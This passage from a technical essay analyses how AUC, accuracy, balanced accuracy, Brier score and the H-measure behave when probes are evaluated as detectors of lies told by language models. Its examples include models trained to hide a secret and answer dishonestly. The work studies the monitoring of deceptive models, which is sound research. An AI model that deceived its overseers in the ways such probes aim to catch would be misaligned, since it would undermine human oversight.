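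Offsets like those between pairs can also separate whole topics. To see their effect, split the pooled AUC according to where each false and each true statement comes from. Let topic $i$ have $F_i$ false statements and topic $j$ have $T_j$ true ones, and let $A_{ij}$ be the share of the $F_i T_j$ combinations in which the false statement scores higher. The number of correctly ordered combinations in that block is $F_i T_j A_{ij}$. Adding up the blocks and dividing by the total number of combinations, $FT$, gives

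$$\text{AUC} = \sum_i \sum_j \frac{F_i T_j}{F\,T}\, A_{ij}$$

*Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (Sudjianto and Liu, 2025) proves this result for models of credit risk and fraud. The terms with $i = j$ are the AUCs within topics, and the rest are comparisons between topics.

Suppose topic 1 has a false statement with a score of 4 and a true one with a score of 2, while topic 2 has a false statement at 1 and a true one at −1. Each topic has an AUC of 1.0. The pooled AUC is lower:

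| | True, topic 1 (score 2) | True, topic 2 (score −1) |
|---|---|---|
| False, topic 1 (score 4) | correct | correct |
| False, topic 2 (score 1) | wrong | correct |

Three of the four comparisons are correct, so the pooled AUC is 0.75. A single threshold classifies at most three of the four statements correctly, so accuracy is also at most 0.75. With separate thresholds of 3 for topic 1 and 0 for topic 2, accuracy would be 1.00.

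Pooled AUC depends little on ranking within topics when the test set covers many topics. If each of $K$ topics has the same number of true statements and the same number of false ones, only $1/K$ of the true-false pairs that AUC compares come from the same topic. That share is about 17% with six topics and 1% with 100.

Pooling topics can therefore hide poor ranking within one of them. In a small example by Sudjianto and Liu, three positive and three negative cases are split between two groups. The AUC is 1.0 in one group and 0.5 in the other, but the pooled AUC is 0.889 because every positive case scores higher than every negative case from the other group.

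### When a probe recognises only the topic

Pooled AUC can be high even when a probe has no information about truth. For example, suppose a test set has 100 statements about cities, 90 of them false, and 100 about animals, 10 of them false, and a probe scores every city statement 1 and every animal statement 0.

| False statement | True statement | Share of combinations | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Animals | 0.81 | 1.0 |
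| Cities | Cities | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Animals | Animals | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Animals | Cities | 0.01 | 0.0 |

The pooled AUC is 0.81 + 0.045 + 0.045 = 0.90. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is also 0.90, because the probe correctly classifies 90 false city statements and 90 true animal statements. Balanced accuracy is 0.90 too, because half the statements in the test set are false. Only the AUC within each topic, 0.50, shows that the probe can't distinguish false statements from true ones on the same topic.

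Giving every topic the same share of false statements removes this problem, and matched pairs do this automatically. Balancing topics is harder when the lies are about a model's own behaviour. To test models with a secret about the user's gender, Cooney and colleagues used 78 questions about gender, which the models were trained to answer dishonestly, and 80 control questions on topics such as age or hair colour. A detector that only recognised questions about gender could separate the two sets perfectly. An AUC for the gender questions alone would be undefined if all the answers were lies.

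This isn't evidence that their detectors used the topic, because doing so would have raised their results, which were mostly poor. Their question set for four other secrets has a more helpful structure, with 40 questions about each secret and 30 additional controls. A question about one model's secret can serve as a control for the other three models, so the same question calls for a lie from one model and an honest answer from another.

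### Adding easy true statements

A test set can also make a probe look better if many of its true statements are easy to recognise. Sumpter (2023) simulated this in *Precision at the indistinguishability threshold*. In his hardest scenario, 1,000 positive cases had a mean score of 10 and 1,000 difficult negative cases had a mean score of 9. He added 100, 1,000 or 10,000 easy negative cases with a mean score of 2. Each group had a standard deviation of 2.

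For a probe with these scores, the positive cases would be false statements and the easy negative cases might be ordinary chat replies. The figures below use the normal model with the threshold fixed at 9.5, midway between the false statements and the difficult true ones.

| Easy true statements added | AUC | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
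| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

The scores of the false statements and the difficult true ones don't change from row to row, so the AUC between these two groups is always 0.64. The pooled AUC rises because a growing share of the comparisons involve an easy true statement, which a false statement outscores 99.8% of the time.

Recall at a 1% false positive rate also rises, from 3% with no easy statements to 23% with 10,000. The test set then has 11,000 true statements, so the probe can wrongly flag 110 of them and stay within the limit. Nearly all of those 110 can come from the 1,000 difficult statements, so the probe can flag about 11% of the difficult true statements. Pairwise accuracy doesn't change, because the added statements have no false partners.

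Sumpter calls this a possible way of "cheating", but the larger test set may be appropriate if it resembles what a monitor would see. If most replies in use are ordinary chat, false alarms on chat matter in proportion to how common it is. But including these replies doesn't help show that a probe can distinguish a lie from an honest answer to the same question. Chat replies that researchers use only to set a threshold do not raise AUC in this way.

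Including easy negative cases in training also shifts the model's constant, as any change in the share of positive training cases does. Sumpter notes that a threshold of 0.5 then produces more errors.

### Wrong labels

If wrong labels are unrelated to a probe's scores, they pull AUC and balanced accuracy towards 0.5 by the same proportion. Let $a$ be the share of statements labelled false that are really true, and $b$ the share labelled true that are really false. Then

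$$\text{measured AUC} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - a - b)\left(\text{real AUC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The formula follows from grouping the comparisons by whether their labels are correct. Both labels are correct in a share $(1-a)(1-b)$ of the comparisons, which contribute the real AUC. Both are wrong in a share $ab$, which contribute 1 minus the real AUC. In the rest, one label is wrong, so both statements belong to the same real class and the comparisons contribute one half on average. The same formula holds for balanced accuracy. It also holds for pairwise accuracy, with $1-2e$ as the factor, if a share $e$ of the pairs have their two labels swapped.

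If 10% of the labels in each class were wrong, a real AUC of 0.92 would appear as 0.84, and a real balanced accuracy of 0.84 would appear as 0.77.

Label errors may be more common than that in some lie-detection data. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the answer key for replies by Llama 3.3 70B in Harm-Pressure Choice, where a reply counts as a lie if the model answers a hazardous question correctly under neutral wording but incorrectly under pressure. The checking model disagreed with the key on 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If every disagreement meant a wrong label, even a perfect detector would have an AUC and a balanced accuracy of only about 0.77.

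That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because the checking model also makes mistakes and a lie label can be correct even when the answer key is wrong. If the language model believes the key's incorrect answer, gives it under neutral wording and abandons it under pressure, it is still contradicting what it believes. Cooney and colleagues say they are unsure how much these errors affect results.

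Researchers make the opposite mistake when they label a false reply a lie but the model believes it. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might repeat the phrase without believing anything about the sky. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open models with similar trained behaviours and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One model trained to treat the user as a woman assumed the user was a man in 23% of tests on new tasks.

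These labels can give the worse lie detector a higher AUC. Suppose 34% of the replies labelled as lies are sincere mistakes, while every reply labelled honest is both true and sincere. A perfect lie detector would give the sincere mistakes the same scores as honest replies, so its AUC would be 0.83 and its recall at most 66% without false alarms. A probe that detected any false statement, whatever the model believed, would have an AUC of 1.00, even though it would wrongly flag every sincere mistake as a lie.

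### Averages across topics and divided pairs

A paper should report the AUC or accuracy for each topic, along with its number of true and false statements, because the way results are averaged can change which probe ranks first. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of probe on 41 data sets and tested them on eight data sets of other kinds. They classified each item separately, using a threshold of zero. The table shows the percentage accuracies for LLaMA2-7b-chat. The numbers of test items are inferred from how the published figures were rounded and the study's limit of 5,000 per data set.

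| Data set | Test items | Logistic regression | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 5,000 | 63.9 | 58.5 |
| TriviaQA | 5,000 | 71.4 | 71.9 |
| SciQ | 2,000 | 76.9 | 82.6 |
| XSum | 5,000 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 5,000 | 80.7 | 71.4 |
| Story Cloze | at most 5,000 | 70.7 | 73.1 |
| HellaSwag | 5,000 | 64.4 | 59.5 |
| CoPA | 200 | 62.0 | 71.0 |
| Mean of the eight | | 69.2 | 70.5 |

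Liu and colleagues give the eight data sets equal weight in their average and conclude that the difference-in-means probe generalises slightly better to new tasks. If every test item counted equally, logistic regression would lead by between 0.3 and 0.8 percentage points, depending on the size of Story Cloze. Weighting data sets equally makes more sense for a claim about new kinds of data, since a data set's size usually has little to do with its importance. But neither average shows that each probe beats the other by more than nine points on at least one data set.

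Researchers can either average the AUCs calculated within each topic or pool the scores from all topics and calculate one AUC, which also includes comparisons between topics. In Sudjianto and Liu's small example, the average is 0.75 and the pooled AUC is 0.889. Researchers should state which one they report, and should leave topics with only true or only false statements out of the average because AUC is undefined for those topics.

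The results also depend on whether researchers kept pairs together when they divided the data into training and test sets. Suppose "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is in the training set, labelled false, and the true statement about Denver is in the test set. A probe that has memorised "Denver" as a sign of falsehood will tend to label the true statement false. If the probe had learned only such associations and every test statement had its partner in the training set, its AUC could fall to 0. But if two versions of the same false statement are split between the sets, memorising the subject gives the right answer and raises the result.

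Putting each question and all its answers and rewrites on the same side of the split prevents both problems. It also keeps pairs together, so that pairwise accuracy can be measured. The members of a pair are still not independent observations, which affects the sampling error of every metric.

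## How large a difference does each metric need to separate two probes?

If accuracy and AUC rank two probes in opposite orders, the disagreement may be sampling noise. Aiersilan's comparison of linear and nonlinear probes used test sets of about 80 items and averaged the results over three training runs. On FEVER, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia, the linear probe for Llama had the higher AUC (0.955 to 0.953) and the nonlinear probe had the higher accuracy (0.863 to 0.858). Three runs of 80 items make 240 decisions, so the nonlinear probe's lead in accuracy is one correct answer, 207 to 206. Accuracy and AUC also ranked the two Qwen probes in opposite orders on another data set, where the accuracies of 0.971 and 0.967 again differ by one answer in 240.

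### The standard error of each metric

The standard error is the typical distance between a result on one test set and the average over many test sets of the same size. For an accuracy $a$ on $N$ independent statements, it is

$$\text{SE}(a) = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N}}$$

AUC needs a longer formula because its comparisons aren't independent. With 100 false and 100 true statements there are 10,000 comparisons, but each statement takes part in 100 of them. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave the standard formula. For an AUC of $A$ with $m$ false and $n$ true statements,

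$$\text{SE}(A) = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{mn}}$$

Here $Q_1$ is the chance that two random false statements both outscore the same true one, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one false statement outscores two random true ones. Both depend on how the scores are distributed, but only slightly, so Hanley and McNeil suggest using the values for exponential distributions:

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

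For an AUC of 0.90 with 100 statements in each class, $Q_1$ is 0.818, $Q_2$ is 0.853 and the standard error is 0.023. In the normal model, the best attainable accuracy at that AUC is 0.82, which has a standard error of 0.027. (The exponential values are slightly cautious. With normal scores, the standard error of the AUC would be about 0.021.)

The last two columns below show how far apart two probes' scores must be, near these values, to differ significantly at the 5% level if each probe has its own test set.

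| Statements per class | SE of AUC 0.90 | SE of accuracy 0.82 | AUC difference needed | Accuracy difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.100 | 0.119 |
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.063 | 0.075 |
| 400 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.024 |

AUC needs a smaller difference than accuracy to separate two probes, but sensitivity also depends on how much each metric changes when a probe improves, and the same improvement can move them by different amounts. In the normal model, raising the separation from 1.81 to 2.01 raises AUC by 0.023 and best attainable accuracy by 0.025. With 100 statements per class, the AUC gain is 0.75 standard errors of the difference and the accuracy gain is 0.67. Detecting the improvement equally well with accuracy would take about a quarter more statements.

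If the true difference between two probes is only just large enough to reach significance, a study of that size will miss it about half the time. Hanley and McNeil calculated the sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a one-sided test. Each probe needs 110 statements per class to distinguish an AUC of 0.80 from 0.90, and 960 per class to distinguish 0.90 from 0.925.

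When falsehoods are rare, the standard error of AUC depends mostly on how many false statements there are. With 20 false and 980 true statements, an AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of 0.046, twice that for the balanced set of 200 statements. An accuracy of 0.82 on the same 1,000 statements has a standard error of 0.012, but this accuracy mostly measures how well the probe does on true statements.

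Measured accuracy and AUC will often favour different probes even when the two probes are equally good. Under the normal model, this happens nearly one time in five if both probes have a true AUC of 0.90 and use the best threshold, and each is tested on its own large test set.

### Two probes on the same statements

Most studies test their probes on the same statements, and the table above is then too pessimistic. A hard statement tends to lower both probes' results, so part of the sampling error cancels when we subtract one from the other. If the two results have a correlation of $r$ across test sets,

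$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2}$$

With 100 statements per class, a correlation of $r = 0.7$ between the two AUCs reduces the difference needed from 0.063 to 0.034. Hanley and McNeil warned that their sample sizes don't suit correlated AUCs. Their 1983 paper, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves*, gives a table for estimating $r$ from the correlations between the ratings.

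For accuracy, the usual paired test is McNemar's, which uses only the statements that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. If the probes are equally accurate, either one is equally likely to be right on each of these statements. Suppose probe 1 classifies 164 of 200 statements correctly and probe 2 classifies 154 correctly. If they disagree on 14 statements, probe 1 must be right on 12 and probe 2 on 2, and equally accurate probes would produce a split at least that uneven about 1% of the time. If they disagree on 60, the split is 35 to 25, and the probability of one at least that uneven is about 25%. The accuracies are 0.82 and 0.77 in both cases, so readers can't run this test on published accuracies alone.

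DeLong's test does something similar for AUC. For each false statement, take the share of true statements it outscores under probe 1 and subtract the same share under probe 2. For each true statement, do the same with the share of false statements that outscore it. The mean of either set of differences equals the difference in AUC. If the variances of the two sets are $S_F^2$ and $S_T^2$, the standard error of that difference is

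$$\sqrt{\frac{S_F^2}{m} + \frac{S_T^2}{n}}$$

A bootstrap is simpler to program and works for either metric. It draws statements at random with replacement, separately from each class, to make a new test set of the original size. Each statement keeps its scores from both probes. The program calculates the difference in the metric between the probes on the new set, then repeats the draw and the calculation a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval.

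### Matched statements and retrained probes

In their basic form, all of these methods assume that the statements are independent. Matched statements aren't, so the methods can underestimate or overestimate the uncertainty. Suppose 200 statements express 50 facts, each in four wordings with the same label, and the probe's successes on any two wordings of a fact have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of an accuracy of 0.82 is then 0.043, rather than the 0.027 calculated by assuming independence.

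Pairs with opposite labels can instead make the standard error smaller. In the last section's example of pair offsets, a high offset makes the false statement easier to catch but also makes the true one more likely to be wrongly flagged, and these changes partly cancel in the AUC. With 100 pairs and an offset spread of 1, the AUC of 0.84 has a standard error of about 0.022, while a calculation that treats the statements as independent gives 0.027.

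The remedy is to bootstrap over whole questions or facts instead of single statements. Each draw includes every version of a fact, true or false, with both probes' scores. This preserves any correlation without requiring us to know its direction first.

Resampling the test set leaves out the variation from training. Maloof, Beiden and Wagner, in *Analysis of Competing Classifiers using Components of Variance of ROC Accuracy Measures*, simulated detection tasks with normally distributed data. For a single classifier, most of the variance came from the limited test sample, but for the difference between two classifiers, their results suggest that most of it came from the limited *training* sample. A paired test on two finished probes can therefore show that one probe is better without showing that its training method is better. To compare training methods, researchers need to retrain both probes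 on several samples of the training data.

Cross-validation trains and tests on different parts of the data in turn, so a different probe scores each part, and the probes' constants may differ. Pooling the scores can therefore disturb the ranking that AUC measures, just as topic offsets do. Bradley avoided this by averaging the AUCs from the separate parts. *A comparison of AUC estimators in small-sample studies* (2009) finds that many standard schemes give AUC estimates with large bias or variance, and recommends leaving out one positive and one negative case at a time, so that a single probe scores both members of every comparison.

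### Is AUC a better measure than accuracy?

Ling, Huang and Zhang (2003), in *AUC*, claimed to prove that AUC is a better measure than accuracy for comparing learning algorithms. They called it "statistically consistent and more discriminating", and gave both terms exact definitions. Take every pair of possible rankings of a test set. Let $R$ be the number of pairs in which the two measures favour the same ranking, and $S$ the number in which they favour opposite ones. Let $P$ be the number in which AUC differs and accuracy ties, and $Q$ the number in which accuracy differs and AUC ties. Then

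$$\text{degree of consistency} = \frac{R}{R+S}, \qquad \text{degree of discriminancy} = \frac{P}{Q}$$

AUC is statistically consistent with accuracy if the first number is above 0.5, and more discriminating if the second is above 1. Ling and colleagues counted all the pairs for small test sets with equal classes, always calling the top half of the ranking positive. Five positive and five negative cases have 252 possible rankings, which make 31,626 pairs:

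| Outcome | Pairs of rankings |
|---|---|
| Both measures favour the same ranking ($R$) | 19,742 |
| They favour opposite rankings ($S$) | 766 |
| AUC differs, accuracy ties ($P$) | 9,416 |
| Accuracy differs, AUC ties ($Q$) | 618 |
| Both tie | 1,084 |

The degree of consistency is 0.963 and the degree of discriminancy is 15.2.

Ling and colleagues' theorems state only that $R$ exceeds $S$ and $P$ exceeds $Q$, for equal classes with the threshold in the middle of the ranking, and the published proofs leave out key steps for lack of space. The high values come from counting, which stopped at 16 cases, as do the results for unequal classes. With 4 positive and 12 negative cases, they found a consistency of 0.890 and a discriminancy of 21.6.

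Consistency also falls as test sets grow. For very long random rankings, the correlation between the two measures is $\sqrt{3}/2$, which implies that consistency approaches 5/6, or about 0.83. Ling and colleagues thought it was approaching 0.94, but their own figure for 16 balanced cases is already lower, at 0.935. All of these figures, like Cortes and Mohri's averages, assume that every ranking is equally likely, which is not true of any useful probe.

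Even with complete proofs, consistency and tie-breaking wouldn't make AUC the right target. Consistency is symmetric, because AUC agrees with accuracy as often as accuracy agrees with AUC, so it can't show which measure to trust when they disagree. Breaking ties is useful only if the tie-breaker matters. Suppose we add a different random number below 0.001 to the accuracy of each of the 252 rankings. The new measure never contradicts accuracy and breaks all of its ties, so it counts as "better" under these definitions, even though it breaks the ties at random. AUC breaks them by how well the scores are ordered on each side of the threshold, which is useful only to someone who will move the threshold or read the ranking.

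### Comparisons on data

Bradley's experiments provide some evidence that AUC detects differences more easily than accuracy does. He compared nine versions of six learning algorithms on six medical data sets, using the same ten training and test splits for each. The algorithms' mean AUCs differed significantly on all six data sets, and their accuracies on five. Relative to the variation between splits, the differences in AUC were also larger than the differences in accuracy on five of the six data sets.

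The two measures ranked the algorithms similarly, with one main exception. The perceptron, a linear classifier like most probes, ranked higher by AUC on every data set:

| Data set | Accuracy (%) | Rank of nine | AUC (%) | Rank of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cell texture | 85.0 | tied last | 97.8 | 4 |
| Bleeding after heart surgery | 72.5 | 6 | 69.8 | 4 |
| Breast cancer | 72.2 | 9 | 94.5 | 6 |
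| Diabetes | 73.6 | 6 | 84.7 | 2 |
| Heart disease, Cleveland | 75.0 | 7 | 91.2 | 1 |
| Heart disease, Hungary | 76.7 | 4 | 87.8 | 1 |

Bradley suspected that the perceptron did badly on breast cancer because no linear boundary separates the classes. Its AUC of 0.945 suggests that the threshold was a bigger problem, since in the normal model that AUC allows an accuracy of about 0.87, well above the perceptron's 0.722.

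Hanczar and colleagues later ran simulations with up to 1,000 observations and found that estimates of AUC could vary much more around the real value than estimates of the error rate, especially in small or unbalanced samples. They urged caution with AUC unless the sample is very large. Rice's *Is the AUC the Best Measure?* (2010), a commentary from an analytics company, contrasts these simulations with Huang and Ling's 2005 follow-up to the consistency argument, which used at most 20 observations.

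The example with 20 false statements shows why that warning is sound. But Rice goes too far in concluding that the error rate is probably the better way to choose a model. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a very stable error rate on unbalanced data, and a stable measure doesn't help us choose between probes if it barely changes when a probe improves.

A more direct test is to see which measure, calculated on a limited sample, picks the model that will do best later. Rosset (2004), in *Model Selection via the AUC*, found that AUC can be the better guide even when the goal is the lowest future error rate. AUC uses more of the information in the scores, so its estimates are less noisy, but it measures something slightly different from accuracy. If the less accurate of two probes has the higher AUC, a larger sample makes selection by AUC more likely to pick that probe. Huang,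 Ling and colleagues (three of the group wrote the 2003 paper) revisited such claims in 2008 in *Proper Model Selection with Significance Test*. Using proper significance tests, they found that selecting by the goal metric can work better.

### Choosing a layer

A language model with 32 layers gives a researcher 32 candidate probes. If the researcher tests them all and reports the best, the result will be too high because the winner probably had some luck. When all the layers are equally good and the errors of any two have a correlation of $r$, the expected excess with 32 layers is about

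$$2.07 \times \text{SE} \times \sqrt{1-r}$$

Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so $r$ is probably high. With 40 statements in each class, a real AUC of 0.90 and a real accuracy of 0.82 would appear as:

| Correlation between layers | Best AUC | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.933 | 0.860 |
| 0.95 | 0.917 | 0.840 |

Ten times as many statements would reduce the excess in the first row to about 0.01 for either metric. The excess is also smaller when one layer is clearly better than the rest.

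Aiersilan chose the layer with the highest average AUC on the test splits, so the published AUCs are probably a little high. This hardly affects the probes' large lead over INSIDE. It matters more for the claim that using one fixed layer per model would lower AUC by at most 0.02 compared with the best layer for each data set. Some of that 0.02 may come from the best layer scoring high by chance, in which case the real loss is even smaller.

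The best layer could also depend on the metric. Suppose the probe at layer 14 has a separation of 2 and a threshold one standard deviation off centre, while the probe at layer 18 has a separation of 1.5 and a well-placed threshold. Layer 14 then has the higher AUC (0.92 against 0.86) but the lower accuracy (0.74 against 0.77). We can't tell whether this happened in Aiersilan's experiments, because the results give accuracy only at the layer with the highest AUC. On the synthetic statements, AUC was close to 1.00 at many layers, and Aiersilan calls the choice among them arbitrary. The linear probe chosen for Llama was at the last layer, where the fixed threshold of 0.5 lowered its accuracy. That threshold might have worked better at another layer with the same AUC.

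Bradley recommended separate training, evaluation and test sets to keep such choices from inflating results. For probes, that means choosing the layer on the evaluation set, then testing only that layer, once, on the test set. A small evaluation set may lead to a slightly worse choice of layer, but it won't inflate the test result. With too little data for three sets, researchers can use cross-validation and choose the layer again within each training portion, keeping all versions of a statement in the same portion.

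## What costs of error does each metric assume?

A larger test set can show which of two probes has the higher accuracy or AUC. Which probe is more useful also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose that a missed falsehood costs $c_M$, a false alarm costs $c_A$, and correct decisions cost nothing. If a share $\pi$ of the statements are false, the expected cost per statement is

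$$\text{cost} = \pi\, c_M\,(1 - \text{TPR}) + (1-\pi)\, c_A\,\text{FPR}$$

If both costs are 1, the average cost per statement is the share of statements misclassified, or 1 minus accuracy. Maximizing accuracy therefore minimizes cost only if the two errors are equally bad and the test set has the same base rate as the material the probe will be used on.

These two conditions can also both fail without changing the best threshold, because that threshold depends only on the ratio of $\pi c_M$ to $(1-\pi)c_A$. If 5% of statements are false and a missed falsehood costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, the ratio is 1, so the most accurate threshold on a test set where half the statements are false also has the lowest expected cost.

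Balanced accuracy gives the two classes equal weight, so each error on the rarer class counts for more, in proportion to that class's rarity. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, calls both choices of cost almost certainly inappropriate, because researchers make them for convenience without considering how serious each kind of error is.

### Probes A and C at different costs

Probe A ranks its ten statements TFFFF TTTTF, and probe C ranks them FFTFT FTFTT. C has the higher AUC, but A has the higher accuracy at its best threshold. This table gives the lowest total cost each probe can reach when a false alarm has a cost of 1.

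| Cost of a missed falsehood | Lowest cost, A | Lowest cost, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 |

If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed falsehood costs 10, A's most accurate threshold, which makes one error of each kind, costs 11. A ranks one false statement last, so it can catch that statement only by flagging everything, which raises five false alarms and costs 5. C catches all five false statements by flagging its top eight, which raises three false alarms and costs 3. A has a lower cost than C only when a missed falsehood costs between half and twice as much as a false alarm.

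### Hand's objection to AUC

Researchers often don't know the costs when they test a probe, but they can average over the plausible ones. Let

$$\theta = \frac{c_A}{c_A + c_M}$$

This is also the break-even probability, since flagging a statement is worthwhile when the probability that it is false exceeds $\theta$. Equal costs give $\theta = 0.5$, and a missed falsehood that costs ten false alarms gives $\theta = 1/11$, or about 0.09. If we scale the two costs to add up to 2, the expected cost becomes

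$$Q(\theta) = 2\left[(1-\theta)\,\pi\,(1-\text{TPR}) + \theta\,(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}\right]$$

which equals the error rate when $\theta = 0.5$. For each $\theta$, take the threshold with the lowest loss, then average these lowest losses using weights that reflect how plausible each $\theta$ is.

Hand showed that AUC is equivalent to an average of this kind, with weights that few people would choose. Suppose first that the ROC curve is concave. Convert each score to $s$, the actual probability that a statement with that score is false, so that the best threshold for a given $\theta$ is $s = \theta$. Now let the weights be the distribution of $s$ among the probe's own statements, with density $g$. Since $s\,g(s) = \pi f_F(s)$ and $(1-s)\,g(s) = (1-\pi) f_T(s)$, where $f_F$ and $f_T$ are the densities for false and true statements, the average lowest loss is

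$$2\pi(1-\pi)\left[\int f_T\,(1-\text{TPR})\,ds + \int f_F\,\text{FPR}\,ds\right] = 4\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUC})$$

Each integral equals 1 − AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement and a random false one in the wrong order. On a balanced test set, the average lowest loss is also 1 − AUC.

The objection is that these weights differ from probe to probe, although a missed lie does the same harm whichever probe misses it. Hand compares this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

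The curves of A and C aren't concave, so Hand's method first replaces each with its convex hull. This merges A's top five statements into one group, 80% of them false, and its bottom five into another, 20% of them false. C's statements form three groups. The top two are both false, half of the middle six are false, and the bottom two are both true. The area under the hull is 0.80 for A and 0.82 for C.

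If we read these areas as average losses, half of A's weight is on $\theta = 0.2$ and half is on $\theta = 0.8$, where one kind of error counts four times as much as the other. For C, 60% of the weight is on $\theta = 0.5$, where both kinds count equally. The other 40% is on $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 1$, where one kind of error doesn't count at all and even a constant answer has no loss.

| Weights on $\theta$ | Average lowest loss, A | Average lowest loss, C |
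|---|---|---|
| From A's scores | 0.200 | 0.120 |
| From C's scores | 0.120 | 0.180 |
| Uniform | 0.160 | 0.150 |
| Beta(2,2) | 0.186 | 0.188 |
| Beta(2,4) | 0.180 | 0.175 |

Comparing the hull areas means comparing A's 0.200 in the first row with C's 0.180 in the second, although the two rows use different weights. Comparing the probes within a single row is fair, but the result depends on the row, because each probe wins under the other's weights.

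### The H-measure

Hand's remedy is to fix the weights before looking at any classifier. He considers uniform weights unappealing because they treat extreme cost ratios as no less plausible than moderate ones. His default is the Beta(2,2) distribution, with density $6\theta(1-\theta)$, which peaks at equal costs and falls to zero at both ends. If $L$ is a probe's average lowest loss under these weights and $L_{\max}$ is that of a useless probe, the H-measure is

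$$H = 1 - \frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

H is 0 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one. A has an H of 0.406 and C has an H of 0.400, so H ranks A above C, while AUC ranks C above A.

Hand recommends asymmetric weights when one error is known to be worse. For example, Beta(2,4) peaks where a missed falsehood is treated as three times as bad as a false alarm, and under those weights C again scores higher. So H weights errors the same way for both probes, but which probe scores higher still depends on the weights chosen. Hand describes the default as partly arbitrary but asks researchers to report it anyway, so that their results are comparable.

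### The reply: thresholds are not always optimal

In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) accept Hand's derivation but reject the assumption that users always find the best threshold. The best threshold on validation data may not be the best on test data, and often isn't when researchers transfer a probe to a new topic.

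Their alternative draws $\theta$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and, independently, sets the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen statement. The expected loss is then

$$2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUC}) + \frac{\pi^2 + (1-\pi)^2}{2}$$

The distribution of costs is now the same for every probe, and a higher AUC always means a lower expected loss. On a balanced test set, the loss ranges from 0.25 for a perfect ranking to 0.75 for a completely reversed one. The loss for a perfect ranking is not zero because the random threshold is usually in the wrong place.

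Flach and colleagues show that, for a finite test set, this loss is 1 minus the balanced accuracy averaged over every possible threshold. A and C had average accuracies of 0.56 and 0.62 in the earlier table, so their losses are 0.44 and 0.38.

They also argue that H is only a variation on an older measure, the area under the cost curve, a plot of the lowest loss against the costs. They consider Beta(2,2) weights no less arbitrary than uniform ones. They see no need for H to depend on the base rate, since a single parameter can combine the base rate with the costs.

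Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate...*, agree that this reading of AUC is coherent but consider it unrealistic, because using a random statement's score as the threshold makes the share of statements flagged equally likely to be anything from almost none to almost all. They also restate the original objection without costs. Suppose users flag any statement whose probability of being false exceeds a cutoff, and we average accuracy over the cutoffs they might choose. Getting AUC from this average again requires a different distribution of cutoffs for each classifier.

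So the two sides agree on the mathematics, and what remains in dispute is how a user would set the threshold.

### How the threshold rule determines the metric

In *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) calculated the expected loss for several ways of choosing a threshold, with $\theta$ uniform between 0 and 1, and found that each way leads to a familiar metric.

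| How the user sets the threshold | Metric that determines the expected loss |
|---|---|
| Keep one threshold whatever the costs | Accuracy |
| Flag statements with a stated probability above $\theta$ | Brier score |
| Flag a share of statements equal to $1-\theta$ | AUC |
| Flag a random share of statements | AUC |
| Find the best threshold for each $\theta$ | Brier score after perfect recalibration |

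(The Brier score is the average squared error of the stated probabilities, so lower is better.)

The first row justifies accuracy more broadly than the cost formula alone does. If the threshold stays fixed, the expected loss equals the error rate for any distribution of $\theta$ with a mean of 0.5, so the two kinds of error don't have to be equally bad in every case. The rule in the third row is less natural for a lie monitor. If a missed lie is four times as bad as a false alarm, the rule flags 80% of replies, even when almost all of them are honest.

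Hernández-Orallo and colleagues illustrate the result with a naive Bayes model, which has an AUC of 0.791, and a decision tree, which has an AUC of 0.671.

| Threshold rule | Expected loss, naive Bayes | Expected loss, decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Set from stated probabilities | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Set from the flagged share | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The decision tree does better under the first two rules, but the naive Bayes model has the lowest loss in the table under the third. The naive Bayes model ranks better, so a user who ignored its probabilities and used the ranking would prefer it, but a user who relied on its probabilities would reject it.

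### What the Brier score detects

If a probe states the probability $p_i$ that statement $i$ is false, and $y_i$ is 1 for a false statement and 0 for a true one, the Brier score is

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

If a probe assigns a 0.9 probability that a statement is false, this adds 0.01 to the Brier score's sum of squared errors when the statement is false and 0.81 when it is true. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25.

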